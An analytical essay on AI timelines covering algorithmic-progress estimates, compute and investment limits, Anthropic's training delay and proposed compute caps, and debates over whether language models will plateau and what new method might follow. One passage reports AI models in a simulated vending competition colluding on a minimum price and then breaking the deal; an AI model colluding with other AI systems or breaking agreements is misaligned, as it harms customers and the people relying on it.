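Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes each year to train a model of the same ability. A 2024 study of pretraining from 2012 to 2023, by Anson Ho and colleagues, found a threefold reduction a year. Whitfill and colleagues use their model to estimate a 3.5-fold reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a reduction of about sixfold.

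MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher estimates, of 16- to 60-fold a year. It measures how much less compute later models needed to match an ability that an earlier model already had. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Inefficient models are easy to improve on, so the lower estimates are probably a better guide to progress at the frontier.

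If algorithms improve sixfold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure, and training compute grows threefold, effective compute grows 18-fold a year. If growth in training compute fell to 1.5-fold and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow ninefold a year, or 76% of the old pace on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the pace would fall to 37%. The disagreement is largely about whether algorithms can keep improving as fast when compute grows more slowly.

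Algorithmic improvements would probably slow at least somewhat if compute growth slowed. Kaplan's figure covers the training of each finished model, but researchers also use compute to test ideas for better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training takes only a tenth of research compute. A company could therefore train its models with little compute and still need enormous numbers of chips for experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

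METR's finding about Anthropic leaves the same gap, because it concerns training compute. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out, a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would multiply progress by only 1.46 (2^0.55), so AI would account for 46% of the increase. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below half, compared with METR's guess of 80%. His correction is plausible, but he infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the company's figures are still needed to confirm it.

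Some algorithms also help more when a model uses more compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, beats its predecessor by a wider margin at larger scales, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If training runs stopped growing, companies would miss out on such gains. Davidson still thinks the effect on software progress is probably small, given how he guesses companies measure that progress.

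Kaplan's disclosure covers most Claude models but perhaps not the strongest, so it doesn't show that large training runs have stopped mattering. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov lowered his estimates for several Claude models but noted that Mythos and Fable could still have used more than 10^26 calculations. Greenblatt had earlier guessed about 10^27 for Mythos, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. Todd noted that Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large, and warned that Anthropic could not keep increasing compute at that rate.

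A compute slowdown would probably leave AI progress at between 37% and 76% of its old pace. Under Greenblatt's formula, keeping algorithms improving at full speed would require research labour to grow by an extra factor of about 1.8 every year (2^(0.45 ÷ 0.55)) if research compute grew 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold. People could not supply that extra labour for long, but AI might if its labour can substitute for experiments.

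### A fall in investment

Companies may also run short of money before they run short of chips. Wiblin estimates that the technology industry is investing about $600 billion in AI in 2026 and needs about the same amount in revenue each year to earn a good return. In October the leading AI companies' revenue was running at around $100 billion a year. It had been growing 5.5-fold a year, and would reach $600 billion in about 12 months at that rate, or in about 20 months if growth slowed to threefold a year. Todd reckons that training runs 100 times larger than those possible in 2028 would take trillions of dollars of investment, which only an industry with trillions in revenue could afford.

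Anthropic's filings show how much it has staked on growth. It has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue that quarter was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Quarterly growth fell to about 47%, from 144% the quarter before, though 47% a quarter still comes to 4.7-fold a year. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

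Investors were still enthusiastic in November. Anthropic's stock market listing on the 19th raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That covers 9% of its spending commitments, so most of the money will have to come from customers, lenders or further share sales. Because suppliers have orders to fill, such commitments should keep compute growing for a while even if investors lose enthusiasm. They would also make a collapse worse if revenue fell short, since suppliers and lenders would lose money at the same time.

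A technical limit on AI progress could lead to a financial one. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which AI automates the work that software can check, then stops improving at everything else. Revenue levels off, freely available models catch up, profit margins shrink, and companies can no longer pay for larger training runs. Wiblin reports that some AI chips are still in full use six to eight years after manufacture, so a crash would probably stop compute from growing but leave most existing chips usable.

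A war over Taiwan would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. Todd thinks new factories in the United States could restore the supply of chips within a couple of years, and that a war might lead governments to spend more on AI.

### A deliberate slowdown

Anthropic has also begun to hold back on purpose. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. Qian found that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be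 enough.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted stronger safeguards first and was moving more than 100 employees to safety, security and compliance. According to UA.News, smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for part of the delay, though Anthropic may extend it if the safety work has not progressed enough by January. The delay is too short to have much effect on when transformative AI arrives, but it shows that a leading company will postpone a major training run while its rivals carry on.

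Amodei also proposed a federal law, because voluntary measures would not bind other companies. The law would require risk assessments before each new training run and let a regulator block the release of a dangerous model. A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

Companies would have to agree on what to limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that each company could promise not to push its pretraining loss below a common limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to Radar Digital.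 A limit on loss alone might encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning.

Limits on training compute have a similar weakness. If a leading model takes fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, regulators who watch only the largest training runs will miss some capable systems. backslashN fears that this undermines most proposals for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. McCandlish responds by proposing a lower threshold, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 calculations since June.

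A limit on research compute would probably slow progress more, since it would also slow the search for better algorithms. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their chips, let an independent auditor check those disclosures, and move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In its example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Cutting that to 15% is a 4.3-fold reduction, equal to about 16 months of growth if compute triples each year. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

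Such a cap might reduce the United States' lead by less than Amodei's warning suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, but estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would still be short of chips. Anthropic estimates the gap at six to 12 months, according to Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*. A one-year delay would erase most or all of that lead if China kept its present pace, so the case for the United States slowing down alone depends heavily on China slowing down as well.

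## Whether language models will stop short

Some people expect language models to keep improving at some kinds of work but to level off before they can do all kinds, however much money and compute they get. Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, posted on LessWrong in March 2025, makes this argument in detail, with predictions that readers can now check. Ruthenis thought no known approach would lead to AGI, and told commenters he was about 80% confident in the overall picture.

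### Four abilities that may be missing

People who expect language models to stop short of transformative AI usually cite one or more of four weaknesses: the models do not learn on the job, they need too many examples, they lack original insight, and their training works best where software can check the answers.

A model's internal numbers stay fixed once training ends. Anything it learns during a task has to fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, or in notes it can look up later. The AI manager of a Stockholm café, an experiment by the start-up Andon Labs, ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, quotes an Andon employee who blamed the context window, saying the AI lost track of orders once they dropped out of it. A larger window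 or better notes might have prevented that, but may not be enough for a job that depends on hundreds of connected facts found nowhere on the internet, such as why a company built its software in a certain way.

People also learn from far fewer examples than language models do. A commenter on *A Bear Case* calculated that a language model with roughly as many connections as a human brain would need about 2,700 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of training text, more than anyone could collect. Another commenter replied that babies do not start from nothing, because evolution has already shaped their brains, much as training shapes a model. That weakens the comparison, but needing so many examples is still a practical problem for skills such as launching a product, because a company cannot stage 100,000 launches for its model to learn from, whereas it can supply as many mathematics problems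 as it likes.

In the comments on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a post from around the start of 2025, Ruthenis explained why he thinks language models lack original insight. In his view, a model finds the closest match among the problems it was trained on and adjusts the details, while a person can build a new picture of the problem and correct it until it fits. He compares the model's method to filling in an irregular shape with paper cut-outs instead of a pencil. Enough cut-outs will come close, but complicated shapes need an enormous number. If he is right, models should be unreliable, do badly on unfamiliar problems, gain little from extra thinking time and produce no real innovations.

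Kokotajlo replied that we would also have seen no innovations so far if models were improving steadily. In his example, GPT-2 is four standard deviations worse than the average person at innovating, and each later generation is one standard deviation better than the last. An observer would see no innovations until the models had nearly caught up with people.

The remaining weakness is that reinforcement learning depends on scored attempts. Programming attempts are easy to score, but the results of a business decision may take a year to appear, and even then nobody knows how the alternative would have turned out. Ruthenis expected this kind of training to produce reliable tools for fixed tasks and to carry over very little to anything else. This is probably the most serious of the four weaknesses, because it helps to explain the others. If software could score a model's judgement over a year-long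 project, companies could train models to have good judgement.

### How Ruthenis's predictions have fared

| Prediction in March 2025 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and its successors will bring only subtle improvements | GPT-5 disappointed many people, but the longest time horizon grew at least sevenfold in the next nine months |
| AI will not become an autonomous software engineer | Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's code, under human direction |
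| Longer reasoning will probably not "solve" mathematics | AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis |
| Reports of AI innovations will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics |
| Reinforcement learning will not carry over to work that is hard to check | Disputed |
| In the 2030s, language models will be very useful tools and nothing more | Too early to tell |

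Ruthenis's prediction about GPT-5's successors has had a fairer test than their names suggest. He meant models with 1,000 to 10,000 times GPT-4's effective compute, which he thought companies might train by 2029. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times GPT-4's training compute. But if algorithms also improved sixfold a year for three and a half years, five times the training compute would amount to about 2,600 times the effective compute. Models in that range therefore probably exist already, and they are much more than subtly better.

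He was too optimistic about FrontierMath. He mostly expected AI to beat it by the end of 2025, but AI came close to full marks about nine months later.

Ruthenis also listed results that would change his mind, including AI founding a new field of science, even a minor one, and AI agents replacing large numbers of experienced programmers in 2025 or 2026. The proofs of autumn 2026 do not amount to a new field. AI has had no large effect on total employment, though programmers could have lost jobs without much change in the total.

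After GPT-5 came out, he gave a 5% chance that the leading models were already generally intelligent, and a 10% chance that they would become so quite suddenly as companies improved them. He gave another 5% to models never becoming generally intelligent but still being able to automate research on language models, and the remaining 80% to their never reaching general intelligence or automating that research. One of his reasons was that models kept failing at simple things, such as counting the letters in a word or answering a familiar riddle with one detail changed. Such a riddle takes a person a minute or two, so a model that can do hours of programming ought to manage it. Each failure tends to disappear in the next generation of models, but similar ones appear.

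The 5% chance given to AI automating research without reaching general intelligence now looks much too low. METR's best guess is that AI already accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic, although people still direct the work. Much AI research has measurable results, so AI might take over that research even if it stopped improving at other kinds of work.

### The apparent stall of 2025

In the second half of 2025, many people thought language models were already levelling off. GPT-5, released in August, fit the existing trend, but Wiblin recalls that the public saw it as a massive flop. AI agents were too unreliable for most uses. In a widely followed series of interviews by Dwarkesh Patel, guests argued that AI could not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, could learn continually, or grew up as animals do. Karpathy dismissed AI agents that October.

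At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought that AI might soon complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time, but GPT-5 managed only 2.3-hour tasks at that rate. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he judged full automation of AI research within three years to be roughly half as likely as before. He lowered his probability that it would happen by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, because he saw steady progress and no sign that it had levelled off soon after GPT-4. He expected the length of task that AI can complete half the time to double about every 170 days.

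Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 changed many people's minds within weeks. In December 2025, programmers began posting whole games and apps that it had built from one short prompt in 10 or 20 hours of unsupervised work. Wiblin could find no progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. His best explanation is that more data and compute had made the model less likely to get any one step wrong.

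Small gains in reliability can look like a sudden new ability. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such projects. At 99.8% it will finish 82%.

Greenblatt expected time horizons to double every 170 days, which implied a horizon of just under five hours by February 2026. METR's rough estimate for the best model that month was more than twice that. By April, his probability of full automation before 2029 had returned to about its level at the start of 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, written before this reversal, noted that AI was getting a bit more useful every month while opinion swung back and forth.

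This episode is good evidence against the claim that AI must acquire some particular ability before it can do useful work. It is weaker evidence against Ruthenis's main argument, because programming has more checkable answers than almost any other job and AI companies had made it their top priority in training.

### New ideas in mathematics

In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt listed what he thought held AI back in research, including long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that some of these problems might be solved soon. The following year, AI produced a series of results that are hard to reconcile with the claim that it only recombines old ideas.

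In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He called it an advance in "creative problem solving" (Willison 2026). In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In August, Willison reported that another OpenAI model had solved ten problems whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each.

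As late as August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* said that AI produced results at the level of PhD researchers but was nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. This was before the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which experienced mathematicians had failed to find for generations.

People who doubt AI's originality can object to how it gets its results. Wiblin describes the unit distance result as patient searching. The model listed the possible ways to disprove the conjecture, eliminated them one by one, and kept working on the last until it succeeded. Few mathematicians had looked for a disproof, because most believed the conjecture. The proof also needed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. One mathematician had started on the same approach but gave up because it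 was laborious and might not work. Wiblin would be more impressed by a flash of insight that recast the problem. But he admits that mathematicians also usually work by applying familiar tools methodically, so most of them wouldn't count as original by this standard either.

A second objection is that, as Willison noted, OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. That number matters for judging how reliable and expensive AI mathematics is, but failed attempts do not make a successful proof any less new.

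Ruthenis argues that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once and can learn only so much in a lifetime. A language model can hold and learn far more, so it may solve a problem with existing tools where a person would have to invent a new concept. He therefore thinks AI could automate formal mathematics and still be unable to invent something like information theory.

This protects his main argument but makes it harder to test. In March 2025 he had written that solving mathematics might invalidate the rest of his predictions. Under his later view, even spectacular proofs are compatible with a ceiling, so they are no longer much evidence for or against one. If wide knowledge and patience are enough for the Riemann hypothesis, they may also be enough for much of AI research, which has a large literature and plenty of experiments with measurable results.

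The mathematician Benjamin Collas argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that theorems and proofs have always been by-products of mathematical work, and that its real product is human understanding. This may well be why mathematics is worth doing, but it does not imply any limit on which problems AI can solve.

It is harder to answer Hassabis's point that posing an important new problem counts for more than solving one. People chose nearly all of these questions, and no proof checker can score the judgement needed to find a question worth years of work. The claim that language models cannot produce new ideas can no longer be defended, but they may still be poor at deciding which new ideas to look for.

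### Loosely specified work

In most jobs, deciding what to do is a large part of the work. The table lists results that Wiblin collected in July 2026, along with later news. It includes GDPval, OpenAI's test of separate office tasks from 44 professions, as a comparison because those tasks are clearly specified. In AA-Briefcase, AI has to complete about a month of work in a field such as product management, starting from thousands of disorganised files.

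| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | AI's work beat a professional's about 40% of the time (September 2025) | Graders preferred the professional's work less than 5% of the time (mid-2026) | Basis of the comparison |
| Vending-Bench 2 | About $1,000 at the end of the year (mid-2025) | About $10,000 (mid-2026) | About $63,000 |
| AA-Briefcase | None | Everything right in about 3% of tasks (mid-2026) | Not given |
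| Stockholm café | $18,000 in the bank at opening (April 2026) | Still no profit (November 2026) | No comparison |
| San Francisco shop | $94,000 in the bank at opening (spring 2026) | $64,000 after about three months | No comparison |

The GDPval result probably overstates AI's performance, because people graded the original answers but AI graded the later ones. The change is still too large to dismiss, as less than a year earlier AI graders had also preferred the professionals' work.

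Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which AI runs a vending machine for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The models start with $500, and their score is the money they have at the end, averaged over five runs. Another year of tenfold growth in scores would take the models past the estimate for a good human player by about spring 2027. But the best strategy is an odd one that involves bargaining suppliers' prices down to almost nothing and selling only high-margin goods, such as family-sized bags of crisps. Some recent models have also scored lower because their training made them less ruthless.

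In a separate version, where AI models ran competing vending machines and could email one another, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure is hard to compare with scores from the solo game because the models were competing with one another.

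Andon Labs' real businesses have done worse. The café sold about $5,700 of food and drink in roughly its first month, but total sales had reached only about $10,400 when Wiblin wrote in the summer. The New Indian Express's *The barista is human* noted that much of the early spending went on one-off setup costs, so the shrinking bank balance did not prove that the café was failing. Setup costs make it harder to explain the November figures. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in sales.

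Most of the money the San Francisco shop lost went on rent. Wiblin thought the AI handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term planning. It once ordered too many toilet seats and put the extras on sale. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September news report that described a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

Neither business proves that language models have a ceiling. Most new cafés run by people fail too, and Andon Labs has no comparable café with a human manager. Still, Ruthenis's argument would lead one to expect an AI that can solve decades-old mathematical problems but cannot keep track of a café's napkin stock.

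The most important question for forecasts is whether AI is improving more slowly at loosely specified work than at well-specified work, and nobody can yet answer it. Wiblin points out that there is no common unit for measuring progress on the two. A model that goes from $1,000 to $10,000 at vending and from 40% to over 95% on office tasks has improved at both, but there is no obvious way to tell which improvement is larger.

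The tests of loosely specified work are also few and unstable. The AI Village, a project that gives models real tasks such as raising money for charity, has changed its models, tasks and technical setup over the past year or two. Its models used to lose track of what they were doing. By July they had raised $2,000 and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, an improvement that is hard to plot on a chart. AA-Briefcase had only just appeared when Wiblin wrote, so it had a single set of scores and could not show a trend.

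All-or-nothing scores can also hide progress. Suppose an AA-Briefcase task had 20 separate requirements. A model that met each one 84% of the time would get everything right in about 3% of tasks, while one that met each 95% of the time would do so in 36%. The score of 3% could therefore mean that AI is far from doing the whole job, or that it is one or two generations away.

Other evidence is mixed. AI's rapid improvement at the freelance jobs Christiano cites suggests that its training carries over to at least some ordinary work, though perhaps not to work where writing the brief is the hard part. But Naam found a widening gap between results on tests and on staff tasks at OpenAI, which suggests the opposite.

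A better experiment would have each new model run the same shop, with the same budget and instructions, and compare the results with those of a shop run by people. If the losses shrank from one model to the next, that would be strong evidence against a ceiling, well before any model made a profit.

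## What could follow a stall

If language models level off before they reach general ability, the date of transformative AI will depend on when researchers find a new method and how fast that method improves. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects such a method to go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years at most. Scott Alexander thinks the new method could arrive about as soon as believers in language models expect AGI. But the search could also take decades, as it has before.

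### Byrnes's argument for a sudden rise

Byrnes's argument, in a June 2025 essay, starts from the claim that language models will never manage long, ambitious projects on their own, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in annual revenue. He keeps his main reasons private because a correct account of what the models lack could help someone add it.

He first described this view in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), and added a note in June 2026 regretting the word "plateau". Each version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the one before, but getting better at chess won't enable it to take over the world. Language models may likewise keep improving at some things while staying bad at others that matter more. Most benchmarks might not show a stall of this kind.

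Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that a better method exists. He thinks the cortex, its outer layer, is more or less a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units, though nobody yet knows how the algorithm works. The design has to be fairly simple, because people have only about 25,000 genes, which must also specify the rest of the body. It is also very general, since people invented farming and rockets with the same brains that had evolved on the savannah.

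He also expects the method to need very little compute. He guesses that a single gaming chip could run it at human speed and even train it from scratch, with less than a thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4. If so, tens of thousands of groups could build it, and rules that cover only large data centres would miss most of them.

Byrnes thinks the system would look unimpressive until late in its development. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, and for most of that time language models would do everything better, so it would attract little money or attention. He thinks that by the time it could do something new, only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate it from superintelligence. He compares it to AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. Getting AlphaZero to the level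 of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took very little more. In his view, the rise to superintelligence does not depend on AI improving its own software, because the system would pass human ability while its developers were still testing it.

Byrnes argued that such a valuable method could still be undiscovered, because a problem can resist for a long time and still have a short solution. He gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a prize that nobody had managed to claim. He also expects language models to help find the new method only in the way ordinary software tools do. METR's guess that AI is behind most of Anthropic's speed-up makes that expectation harder to believe, although improving an existing method may be easier than finding a new one. If language models can do more than he expects, the search will be shorter.

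### Greenblatt's replies

In a 2025 reply to Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt gave about a 65% chance that language models will be the main route to AGI if it arrives before 2035. He disagreed with Byrnes about how suddenly superintelligence could arrive. He gave only a 3% chance that a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100 chips would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. He gave a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI fully automates AI research. He expects the rise to superintelligence to take between six months and a few years, and possibly a decade.

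His main reason is that compute drives much of the progress in AI, so new abilities tend to appear first on very large machines. The first working version of a brain-like method might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, but companies would still run it on their biggest clusters. So more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would have trained a less efficient system that could do much of AI research.

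Byrnes replied that he could not see what would hold the method back during that period. He said that once researchers understood the brain's algorithm in outline, they could fill in the details from 100,000 neuroscience papers. Greenblatt thinks closing the efficiency gap would itself be slow. He points out that the core of a language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet getting from there to today's systems took years of research.

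Past rates of improvement give a rough idea of how long this might take. At the threefold yearly gain that Anson Ho and colleagues found, closing a thousandfold gap would take 6.3 years. MIRI's post on catch-up progress forecasts about a twentyfold gain over the next year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. At twentyfold a year, the gap would close in 2.3 years. Both rates are based on progress in language models, so they may not apply to a very different method, but the resulting times are closer to Greenblatt's timescale than to a few weeks.

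Greenblatt also expects the method to pass through weaker stages that people would notice. Developers could combine an early version with a language model, which would speed up the existing trend rather than cause a sudden jump. Another commenter argued that evolution works by small improvements, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful before the whole was complete. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine in small steps, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

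Byrnes accepts that worse versions will come first, but thinks they will all be too weak to interest anyone. He doubts that developers could usefully attach parts of the method to a language model, because the cortex is the part that matters and companies already know the brain's other tricks. He also thinks imitation would get in the way, because a language model that encounters something puzzling learns to repeat it instead of asking what it means, as a person would.

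The two also disagree about what the history of Go programs implies for AI. Byrnes compares language models to the older Go programs and the new method to AlphaGo, which overtook them. Greenblatt replied that if the comparison holds, language models will first do a large share of human work, and the new method will then need a year or two and a great deal of hardware to beat the best people. Byrnes instead describes a small team surprising an unprepared world. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. If compute grew fourfold a year, an increase of that size would take two and a half to four years. But a company that had been testing the method on a small fraction of its chips could move it to the rest at once.

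### How many ideas mattered

During the exchange, Byrnes asked what algorithmic progress in language models had consisted of, and in February 2026 he published his own answer in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He wanted to know whether a field approaches its best possible efficiency soon after finding the right idea, or only after thousands of person-years of small improvements. If it happens soon after, a new method could reach its full strength very quickly.

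He concluded that, apart from the transformer and the right training settings, better learning algorithms had improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He thinks this 600-fold saving could break down into sixfold from cheaper hardware, eightfold from better data, fivefold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from software tuned to the chips. A commenter on the earlier version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected that he should also count reinforcement learning, since it lets a small model match a much larger one trained without it.

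Experiments support Byrnes's claim that the number of important ideas is small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed key innovations one at a time from small models, which explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature accounted for a further gain of less than tenfold. MIT FutureTech's summary of the work, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gain to innovations that help more as compute increases.

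However, this result counts against Byrnes's claim about compute. If the ideas that mattered most showed their full value only in large training runs, the next one may too. It could look mediocre in a small test and then far outperform other methods on a large cluster. The rise would still be sudden, but it would happen at a company with many chips.

### Alexander's waiting-time rule

Alexander grants, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), that language models may never become AGI. He argues that this would not put AGI far off, because major advances in AI have been coming every several years. To estimate the wait for the next one, he uses a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law:

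S(t) = T ÷ (T + t)

If the last comparable advance came T years ago, there is a 25% chance that the next one comes within T/3 years and a 50% chance that it comes within T years. Alexander dates language models to 2017, 9 years ago, which gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within 3 years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, 16 years ago, which gives a 25% chance of an advance of that size within 5.3 years. Many people who expect language models to reach AGI think that will take about as long.

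He explains the intuition behind the rule with an example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published the same month. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers and sees a sign saying that one last erupted ten minutes ago can reasonably expect another eruption soon. If the sign said 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be very surprising.

The rule also follows from a more explicit assumption, as Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows. Suppose advances come at a constant yearly rate k, which nobody knows, and every rate between zero and some maximum K is equally likely. For a known k, the chance of no advance in t years is e^(−kt). Averaging that over all the possible rates gives (1 − e^(−Kt)) ÷ Kt, which is very close to 1 ÷ Kt once t is fairly long. T years have already passed without an advance, so the chance of lasting another t years is the chance of lasting T + t years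 divided by the chance of lasting T:

(1 ÷ K(T + t)) ÷ (1 ÷ KT) = T ÷ (T + t)

The distribution has a very long tail, with a 25% chance that an advance as large as language models takes more than 27 years to arrive and a 10% chance that it takes more than 81.

### How far to trust the rule

The answer depends heavily on which advance the new method has to match. The table applies Alexander's rule to the last five of the six entries on his list.

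| Last comparable advance | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Training on human ratings, chatbots (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years |
| Transformer and language models (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early layered neural network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

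Alexander chooses those two rows because the brain is a neural network, so AGI will very likely use one, and because deep learning seems a reasonable way to imitate how the brain learns. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, thinks the first AGI may come from another kind of deep learning. Gary Marcus expects a mixture of deep learning and something else. But Byrnes wrote in 2023 that he thought the most likely route was outside deep learning, because the brain's networks are not "deep". A break that large might belong nearer the bottom of the table. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new method would arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he would not rule out an earlier or later date.

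An advance as large as the transformer may not be enough for AGI. If half of such advances were enough, the chance of a sufficient one within three years would be about 12%, and it would take about nine years to reach 25%. This is a serious gap in Alexander's argument, because people who think language models will stop short of AGI believe that neither deep learning nor the transformer was enough.

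The rule became well known through Gott (1993), who reasoned that an observer is unlikely to be looking at a special moment. The physicist Carlton Caves raises a more general objection in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He shows that Gott's reasoning works only when the observer does not know how long the thing has already lasted. Once the observer knows its age, the forecast depends on their prior beliefs about how long such things last. Caves would use the rule only when there is no other clue to the timescale.

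He gives the example of the Chicago White Sox, who in 1996 had not won the World Series since 1917. The rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, while treating them as one of 30 equally good teams gave 26%. They won in 2005, which proves little by itself, but the second estimate was better founded because it used information about how the competition works. Forecasters have similar information about AI, since they know roughly how fast the numbers of researchers and chips have been growing.

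Alexander thinks that advances get harder to find, but that growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for this, so the gaps between advances stay about the same length. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems may soon add to the research workforce, so he expects the next gap to be shorter.

Under Ord's version of the rule, if the yearly chance of an advance has risen in proportion to the time since the last one, S(t) becomes (T ÷ (T + t))², and the 25% point for language models moves from 3 years to 1.4. If the chance has fallen with the square root of that time, the exponent becomes one half and the 25% point moves to 7 years.

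But most of the new researchers work on language models. Alexander himself says that leading companies will not risk money on alternatives while language models keep improving. Researchers have therefore searched for a new method less since 2017 than the size of the field suggests. Their failure to find one is weaker evidence that it is hard to find, but it also means that a serious search may not begin until a stall has started.

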